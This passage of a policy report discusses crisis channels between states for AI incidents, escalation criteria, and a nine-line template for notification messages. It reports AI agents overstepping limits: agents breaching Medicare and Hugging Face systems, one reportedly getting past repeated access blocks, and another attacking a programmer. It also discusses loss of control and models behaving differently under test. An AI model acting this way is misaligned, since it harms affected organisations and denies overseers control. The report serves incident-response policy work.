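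The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, suggested an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the idea in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. When a crewed ship swerves towards another, the second captain can radio the first to ask what he is doing, but an uncrewed vessel may have nobody aboard to ask, and even its commanders ashore may not know why it turned.

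Rules of conduct for such encounters would prevent some incidents, which no hotline can do. They would also give a lookout a standard for judging whether a drone was behaving oddly. However, Wang's criticism that the existing US–China rules suit only chance meetings would apply to rules for drones too. The proposal also leaves out civilian agents, which caused the best-documented incidents of 2026.

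The arrangement the two governments have described so far is most like Karson and Koh's channel, with civilians in charge and no published commitment beyond communication. Adding Karson and Koh's routine exchanges and ban on attribution would take little effort, and the ban would make it easier for a junior official to send a message without asking a minister. But a voluntary channel may go nearly unused, as the voluntary cyber channels have.

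IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) later proposed a standing dialogue to go with the messages, modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998. Godek and Elmgren conclude from such precedents that the United States and China can keep a dialogue going if it meets regularly, stays narrow in scope and offers each side something it values.

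The maritime talks are a mixed precedent. China suspended them in 2022, but they had lasted for 24 years by then and later resumed, which is a better record than that of the AI talks begun in Geneva. Regular meetings also let officials review past incidents, which a message line does not. If Washington thinks that Beijing should have reported an incident in March, officials can argue about it calmly in June with the logs in front of them.

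These proposals follow different models but could work in sequence. It would be sensible to open a voluntary channel first, review its messages at regular meetings, and then make notification compulsory for the kinds of incident both countries have reported. Negotiators could use those cases to define an AI incident. Yuyuan Tantian similarly argues that without notifications the two countries cannot build up the record of cases they need to learn how the risks develop. This approach is slow, so a severe incident could come before the countries are in the habit of reporting and before they have a duty to notify each other.

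### The Paris Call and the United Nations

A wider group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

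The Paris Call's most useful feature is that companies signed it themselves, because an agreement between governments reaches developers only through national law. But the Call sets no deadline for sharing alerts, so a signatory that waited 29 days, as OpenAI did over the Medicare breach, could still say that it had shared one.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Call. It therefore cannot help with the most dangerous misunderstanding, one between the two leading AI powers. If the signatories agree on whom to alert and how soon, it could help a smaller country hear from an American developer without waiting for the US government.

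UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a more ambitious proposal on 23 November. He called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). A global framework could reach countries that have no line to Washington or Beijing. The timetable looks optimistic, because UN members have been discussing national contacts for cyber incidents since 2013 and still have no agreed message template.

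American opposition to global AI regulation, which Trump stated at the Shenzhen summit, is a further obstacle (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He had agreed to the channel with China two months earlier, so he evidently objects to common rules but not to all communication. A UN effort is more likely to win American support if it starts with contacts and message formats than if it starts with oversight.

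### Could the talks turn into limits on AI?

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, objects that talks with China about AI risk may lead to limits on AI development. Diplomats who meet to discuss accidents might move on to preventing them, and could then easily start deciding which systems companies may build or release. If only American companies obeyed the limits, the United States would lose ground to China with no gain in safety.

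Some proposals already go beyond reporting incidents, though none is a limit on development. Bessent wants to exchange practices for testing models before release. Gilad Abiri argues in Caixin that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. Yuyuan Tantian wants more countries to have a say.

Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that talks between the two countries begin as a technical exchange about a short list of narrowly defined risks, with each side free to share the tools it has developed. Red lines and restrictions on release might come later, but only after gradual confidence-building had restored a minimum of trust. The paper recommends keeping talks on regulation or export controls separate.

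A sceptic could answer that this concedes the point, since it treats limits on AI as the eventual outcome and only asks for patience. A better reply is that either government can stop at any stage, and that the talks have not made Washington noticeably more accommodating. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, for example, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. People who think limits on AI would be wise will not see drift towards them as a danger.

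The objection also applies much more strongly to the Dialogue than to the channel. A message reporting that an agent has escaped doesn't restrict anyone's research. A series of such messages might strengthen the case for limits, but only because the incidents had happened, and hiding them from a rival would be a poor way to argue against limits. But the two governments seem to be leaving the channel's details to the Dialogue, so a dispute over pre-release testing could delay an agreement on who answers the line. They could avoid this by settling the channel's details in a separate, short technical document, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963.

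## Which incidents should trigger a message to another state?

The United States and China have not published which AI incidents call for a message on their new channel. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) report in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* that no working criteria exist for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. They developed their own, drawing on health, finance and other fields, and tried them on ten cases.

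### Too many messages or too few

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching through "billions" of agent runs. If one run in ten million entered a foreign system without permission, each billion runs would produce 100 messages. The American risk reduction centre handled 26 cyber messages in six years. Frequent notices swamp the officials who read them. They also expose secrets, because a rival can compare them with its own logs and learn which intrusions the sender's monitoring misses.

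A high threshold delays the warning until the other side has reached its own conclusion. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A government that waited for that much harm would be warning a country already in an emergency. Gomez and colleagues add that developers often can't see the harm. A company may know that someone has stolen a model's weights but not what the thieves do next. Yet under SB 53, such a theft becomes a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury.

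### Rules from health, finance, aviation and nuclear safety

The International Health Regulations of 2005, which govern how states warn each other about outbreaks, combine a fixed list with a short test. A state must always notify the World Health Organization of smallpox, polio from the wild virus, a new subtype of human influenza or SARS. For any other event, officials ask four questions:

- Is it serious?
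- Is it unusual?
- Could it spread internationally?
- Could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

Two yeses make notification compulsory, and the state then has 24 hours. It need not have confirmed the cause.

The last question, about how other countries are likely to react, may be the most useful for AI incidents, although it looks the least relevant. The equivalent for an AI incident is whether the affected state could mistake it for an attack. An official can answer that without measuring any harm, and preventing such mistakes is the main purpose of a crisis channel. Gomez and colleagues' criteria do not include this question.

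Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a financial firm's computer failure counts as major if it affects a critical service and crosses thresholds such as 100,000 clients affected, 24 hours' duration, two member states affected or €100,000 in losses. Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument, but they would be harder to apply to AI incidents, because the owner of a stray agent may not know how many systems it has entered. DORA's rule for repeated small failures would be easier to adopt. Firms check every month for incidents with the same apparent root cause, and those from the past six months count as major if together they would cross the thresholds.

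Aviation is the best model for near misses. Under international rules, the sole purpose of investigating an accident or incident is to prevent another, not to assign blame. Gomez and colleagues consider this principle essential to getting enough near-miss reports for the data to be useful. Rival governments will find the principle harder to follow than airlines do, although Karson and Koh's ban on attribution would serve a similar purpose.

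Under the 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, the duty to notify depends on whether a release could cross a border. Governments use the seven-level severity scale, introduced four years later, to inform the public. An operator can therefore warn neighbouring states before anyone has agreed how severe the accident is. Officials handling AI incidents should also be able to send a warning before they agree on a severity rating, because that could take weeks.

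### Eight questions, ten cases

Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, an official works through eight questions and reaches one of three results: escalation, which calls for an international response; an alert, which offers information or help; or no action. The official first asks whether AI helped cause the event and whether the event is within scope. The third question is the counterpart of the health regulations' fixed list. It calls for immediate escalation, even if nobody has yet been hurt, when:

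- a model has given expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone has taken the weights of a model with serious potential for misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained
- a developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down its system

The fourth question is whether incidents form a pattern. Officials assess incidents together if they share a technical component and occur within about 30 days of each other. The window is 60 days for similar uses of AI and 90 days for similar behaviour in different models. The fifth question concerns severity, rated on the MIT AI Risk Repository's five-level scale from negligible to catastrophic. Level 4, "severe", is enough for escalation. The sixth is whether the harm has reached two countries, or is spreading in a way that needs action abroad. The seventh is whether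 permanent damage in one country affects others. The last produces an alert for near misses that could have reached level 4 and might recur in other companies' systems or other countries.

When officials cannot yet tell whether damage is permanent, they assume the worst and revise the assessment later, a rule Gomez and colleagues take from environmental economics. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping one's options open has a value of its own when damage may be irreversible and better information is on its way. Between rivals, however, a first message that calls an accident potentially catastrophic may cause the alarm it was meant to prevent. A government could assume the worst when deciding whether to send a message, but leave that assessment out of the message.

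The ten test cases came out as follows:

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked state hackers used Claude against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severity |
| Grok users made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate | Spread across 12 or more jurisdictions |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Spread across borders |
| Russian military intelligence ran an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Combined severity |
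| A Russian network seeded the web with disinformation for AI models to learn | Escalate | Combined severity |
| An agent platform, Moltbook, left its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| An agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot | No action | No confirmed AI role |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to choose targets | No action | Military use |
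| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police before a Canadian school shooting | No action | AI not a cause |

Gomez and colleagues conclude that the framework works reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role is clear. But hardly any of the five escalations would suit a crisis channel. Three were deliberate state operations, which the states responsible would not report. The other two were slow, continuing harms that no duty officer could resolve overnight. The two alerts look most like the Medicare breach. The framework is designed to find incidents that need international cooperation, which are not always the ones one government urgently needs to explain to another.

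The test also can't show how many messages the rules would produce, because Gomez and colleagues chose the cases to cover different kinds of risk and graded them themselves. Estimating that number would require applying the rules to a random sample of incidents, preferably with several people grading each one separately.

Gomez and colleagues graded some incidents unevenly. Their discussion says the chatbot case did not reach level 4 in any category of harm, but their detailed results give it a combined score of 4. They admit that the scale barely works for psychological harm. They also excluded the Israeli case as military, although their written criteria don't exclude any field. They suggest referring military cases elsewhere. For the United States and China, this could mean using the planned military memorandum.

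### China's grades and RAND's warning about loss of control

China already grades AI incidents domestically. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as subjects for "mass monitoring and prevention". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes more detailed guidelines that TC260, a national standards committee, issued that September for providers of generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and four levels of severity. They also set out what to do in four phases, from prevention to recovery.

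The two countries could probably agree on the top grade quickly. Zhang and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that causes at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and they consider this consistent with both SB 53 and the highest level in China's plan for natural disasters. Lower grades would be harder to match. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security problems, so Chinese officials might rank a chatbot's political output as serious while Americans would not count it as an incident. The two governments don't need a common scale, though, because each could keep its own and tell the other which grades lead to a message.

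Governments most need a clear trigger for loss-of-control incidents, and they do not have one. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at RAND found that AI companies' published safety frameworks contain no clear threshold for when such an incident should set off an emergency response. They also found no agreement on which warning signs to look for. Detection depends on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Freely downloadable models are even harder to monitor because anyone can modify them unobserved. Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it, and developers to write escalation procedures and rehearse them regularly.

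Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that laws and company policies use the term "loss of control" although policymakers share no usable understanding of it. Gruetzemacher (2026) adopts a strict definition from the International AI Safety Report, under which a system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would not qualify, because OpenAI could stop them once it knew what they were doing. Gomez and colleagues' trigger, that the developer cannot confirm its ability to intervene, might have covered the days before OpenAI knew. Their trigger is better for a crisis channel because an official can apply it on the first day, whereas showing that control is impossible to regain takes several failed attempts.

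### Is suspicion enough?

Rules differ on how certain it must be that AI was involved. SB 53 requires that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. The EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose models also covers incidents in which the link is only reasonably likely or, if someone has died, only suspected. Gomez and colleagues would keep a doubtful case open while officials gather evidence. They accept that escalating on weak evidence can cause needless alarm and damage trust in the process, while waiting can let the harm spread. In their test, they discarded the ricin plot, in which AI's role was unknown, and then asked whether such cases needed a "hold for investigation" status.

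A government should message another state when it suspects that a system developed or run in its own country has caused trouble there, even without proof. It can send a short correction if the suspicion is wrong, but if the suspicion is right and it has waited for proof, the other state may have spent those days preparing a response. To limit false alarms, the rule could require at least one piece of evidence pointing to the system, such as a matching network address or a stolen password in an agent's records. It need not require proof that the system was AI, because a foreign ministry will want to hear about a runaway program from an American company whether or not engineers would call it an agent.

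A victim that suspects a foreign model was involved should send a question instead, like the reports of unidentified objects under the 1971 agreement. Many exchanges would probably begin this way. Gomez and colleagues cite a finding that over a third of recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, have no known developer.

### When a company holds the evidence

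A government can't apply any of these rules to an incident that a company has not reported. Gomez and colleagues point out that EU rules largely let developers decide whether to mention a near miss, even though they have the strongest commercial reason not to. The Canadian case shows how a company's own threshold can fail even when the company acts in good faith. OpenAI closed a user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case fell short of its internal standard for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a mass shooting.

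One sensible approach is to divide the decision between companies and governments. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, recommend working out who can observe what at each stage of an incident and basing the triggers on that. A company can see that its agent used a password nobody gave it, that its model weights have been copied outside its systems, or that a shutdown command has failed. Any of these should oblige it to tell its government, whatever it thinks of the consequences. Officials can then judge whether another state might misread the event, which a company's security team is poorly placed to do.

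A single company cannot detect some patterns. Gomez and colleagues found that the Russian influence campaign produced no signal in developers' systems. French intelligence analysts, journalists and a media-auditing firm pieced it together. For accidents, a national office that receives reports from several developers could notice that two developers' agents had failed in the same way within a month.

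If the duty to report begins when a company discovers an incident, a company that doesn't look for incidents has nothing to report. OpenAI was slow to notice even the Hugging Face intrusion. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose problems. Governments could also require a company that finds one such incident to search its records for others by a fixed date.

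### The Medicare breach under three rules

The Medicare breach is a good test of the rules below because it was minor but sensitive. In an email quoted by Information Age, OpenAI admitted that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. The agent also reportedly got past repeated access blocks, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page. OpenAI had documented all this internally by 12 August, and none of the rules could have required a message before OpenAI knew what had happened.

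A harm threshold would not have required a message to anyone about the Medicare breach, whether it used SB 53's figures or was set at level 4. Nobody died, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal records. Gomez and colleagues put the actual harm from the Moltbook exposure at level 2 or 3, even though it revealed about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, and the Medicare breach is very unlikely to rank higher.

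Under the four questions adapted from the health regulations, the United States would have had to notify Australia of the breach, because two of the answers are yes. The breach was not serious, but it was unusual, as the first known case of its kind, and Australia could have taken it for espionage. The message would have gone to Australia's national point of contact rather than an inbox at Services Australia. If OpenAI had one day to tell the US government, which then had one day to tell Australia, the message would have been due on 14 August, 27 days before OpenAI's email. If OpenAI instead had the 15 days that SB 53 allows for critical safety incidents, the message would have been due on 28 August, 13 days before the email.

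Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, the breach alone would probably have led to an alert. It had ended, affected only one country and fell short of level 4, but an agent that could run commands on a health insurer's server might have done much worse. A strict official could still have chosen no action, arguing that nobody had narrowly averted a worse outcome.

The result changes if officials count the breach together with the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI's internal agents caused both, less than a month apart, which falls within even the shortest window for related incidents. Together they harmed organisations in two countries, which is enough for escalation. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems were potentially compromised, which would strengthen the case for treating the breach as part of a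 pattern. But in August only OpenAI knew about both intrusions, so it would have had to make the connection itself.

Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institutions would send and receive an alert or an escalation. Australia would have been the obvious recipient. Other governments with public data portals would also have had reason to want the warning, since OpenAI's agents might have tried the same methods on them.

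## What should a precleared message say, and who approves it?

When an official decides that an incident calls for a message to another state, someone may have to write it at night, with most of the facts still missing. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that governments should settle the technical and political language while things are calm, so that they don't have to negotiate from scratch in an AI crisis. Its example is the treaty amendment adopted in Kigali in 2016 to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. A full draft had existed for years, so governments could agree quickly once the politics allowed. The case for drafting early is stronger for a first message about a runaway agent, which is much shorter than a treaty but may have to go out within the hour.

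No government appears to have published a template for messages between states about AI incidents, so the nine-line template below is an illustration. It borrows from two forms that officials designed for other purposes.

### What two existing forms offer

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) wants countries to collect comparable reports of AI incidents and learn from them. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) cuts 88 possible items to 29, of which seven are compulsory: a title, a description, how AI was related to the incident, who is reporting it, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

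The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft form for companies that must report a serious incident to a national regulator. The Commission wants its approach to fit the OECD's, but the two organisations' forms still differ a good deal.

| What a foreign government needs | OECD framework | Commission's draft form |
|---|---|---|
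| Sender | Compulsory | Yes, with postal address |
| Time of the event | Optional, date only | Yes, dates only |
| What happened | Compulsory | Yes, together with the likely cause |
| What is not known | No field | Partly, under planned investigations |
| Confidence | No field | No field |
| Systems affected | Optional box for critical infrastructure | Boxes for type of harm and number of users |
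| Containment | Optional | Yes |
| Request to the recipient | No field | No field |
| Time of the next message | No field | Yes, date only |

The OECD framework makes the date, the country and the developer's name optional. That makes sense for a database that accepts reports from anyone, but a foreign government needs to know the time and place first. Some of the compulsory items are poorly suited to diplomacy. A government that rates the severity of damage in another country may seem to belittle it by choosing "incident" or cause alarm by choosing "disaster". One possible answer to the question of how AI was related to the event is "failure to comply with legal frameworks", which a foreign ministry would read as a confession. The optional question about how far the AI system acted without human approval is more useful, though it can wait for a later message.

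The Commission's form is closer to what a crisis channel needs, because the sender marks each report as initial, follow-up or final and says when to expect the next one. But it is too slow and too long. The "date and time of detection" field has room only for a date, and many other fields are for details such as street addresses and batch numbers.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a second form, for the general-purpose models it considers most risky, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. On this form, a company also recommends actions to the authorities and records any information that is still missing, according to the law firm act legal's summary, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A message between states should include both.

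### Nine lines

1. **Sender and recipient.** The sender names its own office and the people the message is for, numbers the message, and attaches a code that proves where it came from. Naming the final readers helps where a central office routes the messages, as in Beijing.
2. **Time.** The sender gives the time of sending in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so that nobody has to convert between time zones.
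3. **What was observed.** This line contains only events that somebody has seen or recorded, and says who.
4. **What is not known.** Cause and intent go here until someone has established them.
5. **Confidence.** Each statement gets one of three agreed labels: "recorded" if the sender has seen the evidence, "reported" if someone has told the sender, and "suspected" otherwise.
6. **Systems affected.** The sender also lists what it has no information about, because the recipient may otherwise assume that everything else is safe.
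7. **Containment.** The sender says whether anyone has stopped the AI system and whether anyone is preserving its records. Stopping an agent is different from deleting it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* forbids companies to alter a system in ways that could hamper an inquiry before they have told the authorities.
8. **Request.** The sender asks for a few things that the recipient can do at once, including an acknowledgement.
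9. **Next message.** The sender gives a time and keeps to it even without news. CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners in four other countries, recommends the same to companies whose services have failed.

### A first message about a port

Suppose a shipping company in State A uses an AI agent to arrange the unloading of its containers. The agent finds a way into the crane-scheduling system of a port in State B and moves the company's containers to the front of the queue. The cranes stop and ships wait offshore. States A and B are rivals. The company calls its government at 05:10 UTC, and an hour later the duty officer sends this message:

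> 1. This is message 1 on incident 27, from the AI incident desk of State A to the AI incident desk of State B, for your port authority and network defence staff. The code is attached.
> 2. We sent this message at 06:10 UTC on 14 March.
> 3. A company in State A has told us that an AI agent it runs entered the crane-scheduling system at your northern port at 02:55 UTC and changed the unloading order.
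> 4. We do not know why the agent did this, whether anyone directed it to, or whether the changes stopped the cranes.
> 5. Lines 3 and 7 are reported. We have not yet seen the company's records.
> 6. Crane scheduling is affected. We have no information about other systems at the port.
> 7. The company says that it shut the agent down at 05:20 UTC and is keeping its records.
> 8. Please acknowledge this message, block the three network addresses attached, and check the crane schedule before using it. Acknowledging does not mean that you accept this account.
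> 9. We will write again by 08:10 UTC, whether or not we know more.

The message contains no apology, denial or company name. Engineers in State B can act on line 8 at once, since blocking three addresses has little downside. The main drawback for State A is that line 3 reveals to a rival that someone from State A was inside its port, possibly before the rival had found out. But without the message, State B would probably have traced the addresses eventually, and would then have had to guess why State A had said nothing.

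### Updates, corrections and the closing report

European law already staggers reports in this way. Under the EU's main cybersecurity directive, organisations send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. Companies reporting an incident with a general-purpose model have between two and 15 days to send the first report, depending on the harm. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, as act legal explains. A crisis channel could use the same order with shorter intervals, because in the port case State B would want news about every two hours until the cranes were moving.

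Each update should repeat all nine lines and mark the changes, so that an official who has just come on duty needs to read only the latest message. It should also be clearly labelled as an update, or a foreign ministry might take it for a second incident. act legal points out that the form for general-purpose models lacks a clear field for this label.

A correction needs its own label because the recipient may have acted on the mistake, but neither of the Commission's forms seems to provide for one. The sender should issue the correction at once and quote the line it replaces. In the port case, it might read: "Correction to message 1, line 7. The company told us that it had shut the agent down at 05:20 UTC. A second copy ran until 07:35 UTC." Officials will be tempted to hold the correction for the next scheduled update, but if State B's engineers have seen the second copy in their own logs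 by then, they will assume that State A was hiding it.

The closing report gives the cause, what the company and the government have changed, and what remains unknown. It may take months. The Commission's draft form includes an extra type of final report for incidents that turned out not to be reportable. This is useful because a government that sent a warning on suspicion alone needs a way to withdraw it without embarrassment. A separate data-exchange agreement would cover the supporting evidence, such as logs.

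### Versions for an ally, a rival and a third state

If State B had been an ally, the duty officer could have added the company's name, an engineer's phone number and an explanation of how the agent got in. The ally could then have closed the security gap that morning. An ally would probably also welcome detailed questions about which of its systems had failed.

A rival might take the same questions for spying, so the version for a rival contains only requests for steps that reveal nothing. It should also arrive privately and before any public statement. Tong Zhao told Mishra that China prefers private, bilateral channels for messages meant to defuse a crisis, and tends to use multilateral meetings for publicity. When China had no direct line to Washington in the early 1970s, it passed messages through Pakistan and Romania. A short, fixed text would also suit an intermediary, who could deliver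 it without paraphrasing.

Suppose State C has ships carrying food waiting outside the port. State C needs to know that the delay has a technical cause under investigation and when to expect another update. It may have no AI incident desk, so the message might go to its contact in the UN's cyber directory or through an embassy. The message might also use plainer language and offer help. It should not describe the weakness in State B's port, because State B has not agreed to share that with anyone.

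All versions should give the same account of what happened and what is not known. Governments share what they are told, so State B would soon ask why State A had told State C something different.

### Who agrees beforehand

At a workshop in Geneva in February 2026, the former Pentagon official David Helvey said that hotlines depend heavily on authority that governments have delegated in advance. *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, reports his view that even the sturdiest system will fail if one party hesitates to respond. The nuclear risk reduction centres delegate this authority through treaty formats, and an AI desk could get it by having its template cleared once and reviewed every year.

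Several bodies would have to agree to the wording. The foreign ministry would check the tone and the recipients, and the cyber agency would check the technical terms. The defence ministry would look for phrases that a foreign military could take as a signal. Intelligence services would identify details that could expose their sources, and government lawyers would consider liability, privacy and criminal investigations. In the United States, the Treasury would also have a say, since it negotiated the channel with China.

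The large AI companies need to agree too, because they hold most of the facts. They would promise to fill in lines 3 to 7 for their own government within an hour or two of finding an incident, and say in advance whether the government may name them. For the first day or so, they should also show the desk any public statement before releasing it. If the shipping company blamed a software bug in a blog post while State A's message listed the cause as unknown, State B would conclude that one of them was lying. CISA similarly advises companies to keep what they tell governments consistent with what they tell the public.

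After that, the blanks could be divided as follows:

| Who decides | What they may fill in or add |
|---|---|
| Duty officer alone | Times, places, systems affected, confidence labels, network addresses, the standard requests, the time of the next message |
| Senior official on call | The company's name, how the agent got in, the closing report |
| Minister or leader | A denial of intent, an admission of responsibility, anything about military forces, blame for another state |

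The person who filled in a line should also be able to correct it, so that corrections don't have to wait for a meeting. If people have died or the two states are already in a crisis, the duty officer should wake the senior official but send the first message without waiting for the official's reply.

The hardest approval to arrange is the intelligence service's. The service may know that the supposed accident was its own operation, and would then want to stop the message. One arrangement would give the service 20 minutes to object, treat silence as consent, and send any objection to a named senior official who must decide whether the message goes out. No template can prevent a government from using this process to hide its own attacks, but the time limit would at least keep a message about a real accident from being held up because nobody at the service responded.

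If duty officers can send messages without a minister's approval, one of them will eventually send something a minister would have stopped, and a rival will learn something it didn't need to know. Limiting officers to facts and standard requests keeps that harm small. Requiring senior approval for every message would bring back the delays that have made other crisis lines so slow.

### Three sentences to settle in advance

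In the first hour, State A cannot honestly write "This was not an attack," the sentence a frightened government most wants to read. Richard Armitage could reassure Moscow in 2001 because his own government had ordered the alert. State A has only just heard of the agent, and a criminal or an employee may have directed it.

A state can issue a more limited denial: "The government of State A did not order this." A leader can say so after asking the armed forces and the intelligence services, which takes hours. The denial should be sent separately, never as part of the first message, because if some first messages included it, a rival would treat its absence from any other as a confession.

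Lawyers will worry most about admitting responsibility. The European Commission's draft reporting form ends with a statement that submitting it does not imply that the report is complete or accurate, or that the AI system failed or caused the incident. The Commission also says that companies do not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident with a general-purpose model, though act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Regulators are used to such disclaimers, but a foreign government told that an account of an intrusion into its port may be inaccurate would wonder why it was sent. Two governments could instead write into their standing agreement that no notification counts as an admission, and leave the disclaimer out of the messages. A minister can still say "We regret the disruption", which acknowledges the harm without saying who was at fault.

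Naming the company lets the victim's engineers search their logs for its products and call its staff. But a leaked name can ruin a firm that reported promptly and did nothing wrong, which could discourage other firms from reporting. Naming the wrong company would be worse, and could easily happen if officials identified the model and assumed that its developer was also running it. A reasonable rule would be to withhold the name from the first message to a rival, give it to an ally if the company has agreed in advance, and confirm it to anyone once it is public.

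### Proving that the message is real

A message about a runaway agent may arrive while other systems are failing, and the recipient needs to know that neither the agent nor a prankster wrote it. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a Russian prankster posing as UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke by phone with Andrzej Duda, then president of Poland. Steins warns in *Securing the Signal* (2025) that even one convincing fake could set off a military response in a crisis.

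Steins proposes that senders identify themselves by fingerprint, iris, face or voice. He rates voice as the easiest of the four to misuse, which is a good argument against relying on it. Iris scans are the most secure, but he expects them to be harder to introduce across different states. For a duty desk, identifying the office matters more than identifying the person. A secret key that only the two desks hold can show which office sent a message, as the taped keys of the 1963 hotline did. Senders could still use a fingerprint to unlock the device inside their own building, so no state would have to give a rival its officials' biometric data.

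The institute's most developed answer is CATALINK, a proposed communication system for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states. *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute, the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, and Technology for Global Security, sets out the design. Each leader would have a Puck, a small computer that does little more than encrypt and send short texts. All the designs would be public, so a government that distrusted foreign hardware could build the device in its own factories. Officials would exchange the encryption keys in person before any crisis.

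The messages would travel over a mesh network, in which many devices pass data along and route around any that fail. Its nodes might be on ships, and it could also use satellites, cables or radio. The network would carry a constant stream of encrypted data, so an eavesdropper could not tell when leaders were talking. Starting the device, then writing, sending and reading a message, would take about ten minutes at best.

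Read receipts and the "distress codes" that the designers want would be especially useful for AI incidents. The sender gets a read receipt only when the recipient's device has decrypted the message, so State A would know that someone in State B had opened its warning, even if no official there had permission to answer. Distress codes would warn that the system itself may be compromised. If a rogue agent had got into State A's networks, a duty officer could use such a code to tell State B not to trust later messages.

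CATALINK does not exist yet, and in March 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology still called it a blueprint. Its designers hoped in 2020 to build the first device in a year for $10–12 million and the network in two years for about $20 million more. The institute says Switzerland and Germany have agreed to support the project through 2027. Much of the cost comes from making the network survive a nuclear war, which few AI incidents would require. Two governments could get most of the benefit from a pair of simple text devices, keys exchanged in person and two or three separate routes between them.

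They should also agree on the order in which to try those routes. In an exercise at the Geneva workshop, damaged undersea cables cut off the internet and secure military links between four fictional nuclear powers. As more systems failed, the players found it harder to tell deliberate deception from a technical fault. Some turned to social media and public speeches, which the other players had trouble believing. Silence on the line is less alarming if the desks have agreed that a printed message with the same code will come through the embassy whenever the line is down.

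### Translation and agreed words

Because most of the template is fixed, translators can finish their work before any incident. The sender would fill in only the addresses and system names, and State B would receive line 8 in its own language, in wording both governments had checked. CATALINK's designers propose a similar stock of "anticipatory" messages that two governments would translate together. Steins suggests short codes for set messages such as "No launch detected". Codes are fast, but a mistyped code can be a valid message with the wrong meaning, so each code should be sent with its full text.

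Some ordinary English words could be misunderstood. "Agent" can also mean a spy. "Incident" can be translated into Chinese as either *shijian* (event) or *shigu* (accident), and *shigu* suggests that nobody meant it to happen. The US and Chinese governments do not share a name for the technology. A list of about 20 terms in both languages, each with an example, would cover the first message. Beijing may be open to this, because Zhao told Mishra that China might promote further work on a nuclear glossary among the five recognised nuclear powers.

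Machine translation could help with updates, which contain more free text. Staff at the American nuclear risk reduction centre are working on AI translation tools, according to Steins (2025), in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*. But a desk reporting that an AI system has gone wrong may have to do without these tools if they run on a network the system has entered.

Agreed words do not help if the recipient doubts that the sender means them. Steins describes how Russia began to use the communication line between American and Russian forces in Syria to make vague threats, until each side questioned the other's sincerity. Russia then warned the Americans to leave a position it was about to attack, and the Americans replied that they were holding it. The Russians misread this reply, attacked and suffered dozens of casualties. An AI channel should carry only notifications and questions,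 so that its users never have to work out whether a message is a warning or a threat.

### Rehearsing the template

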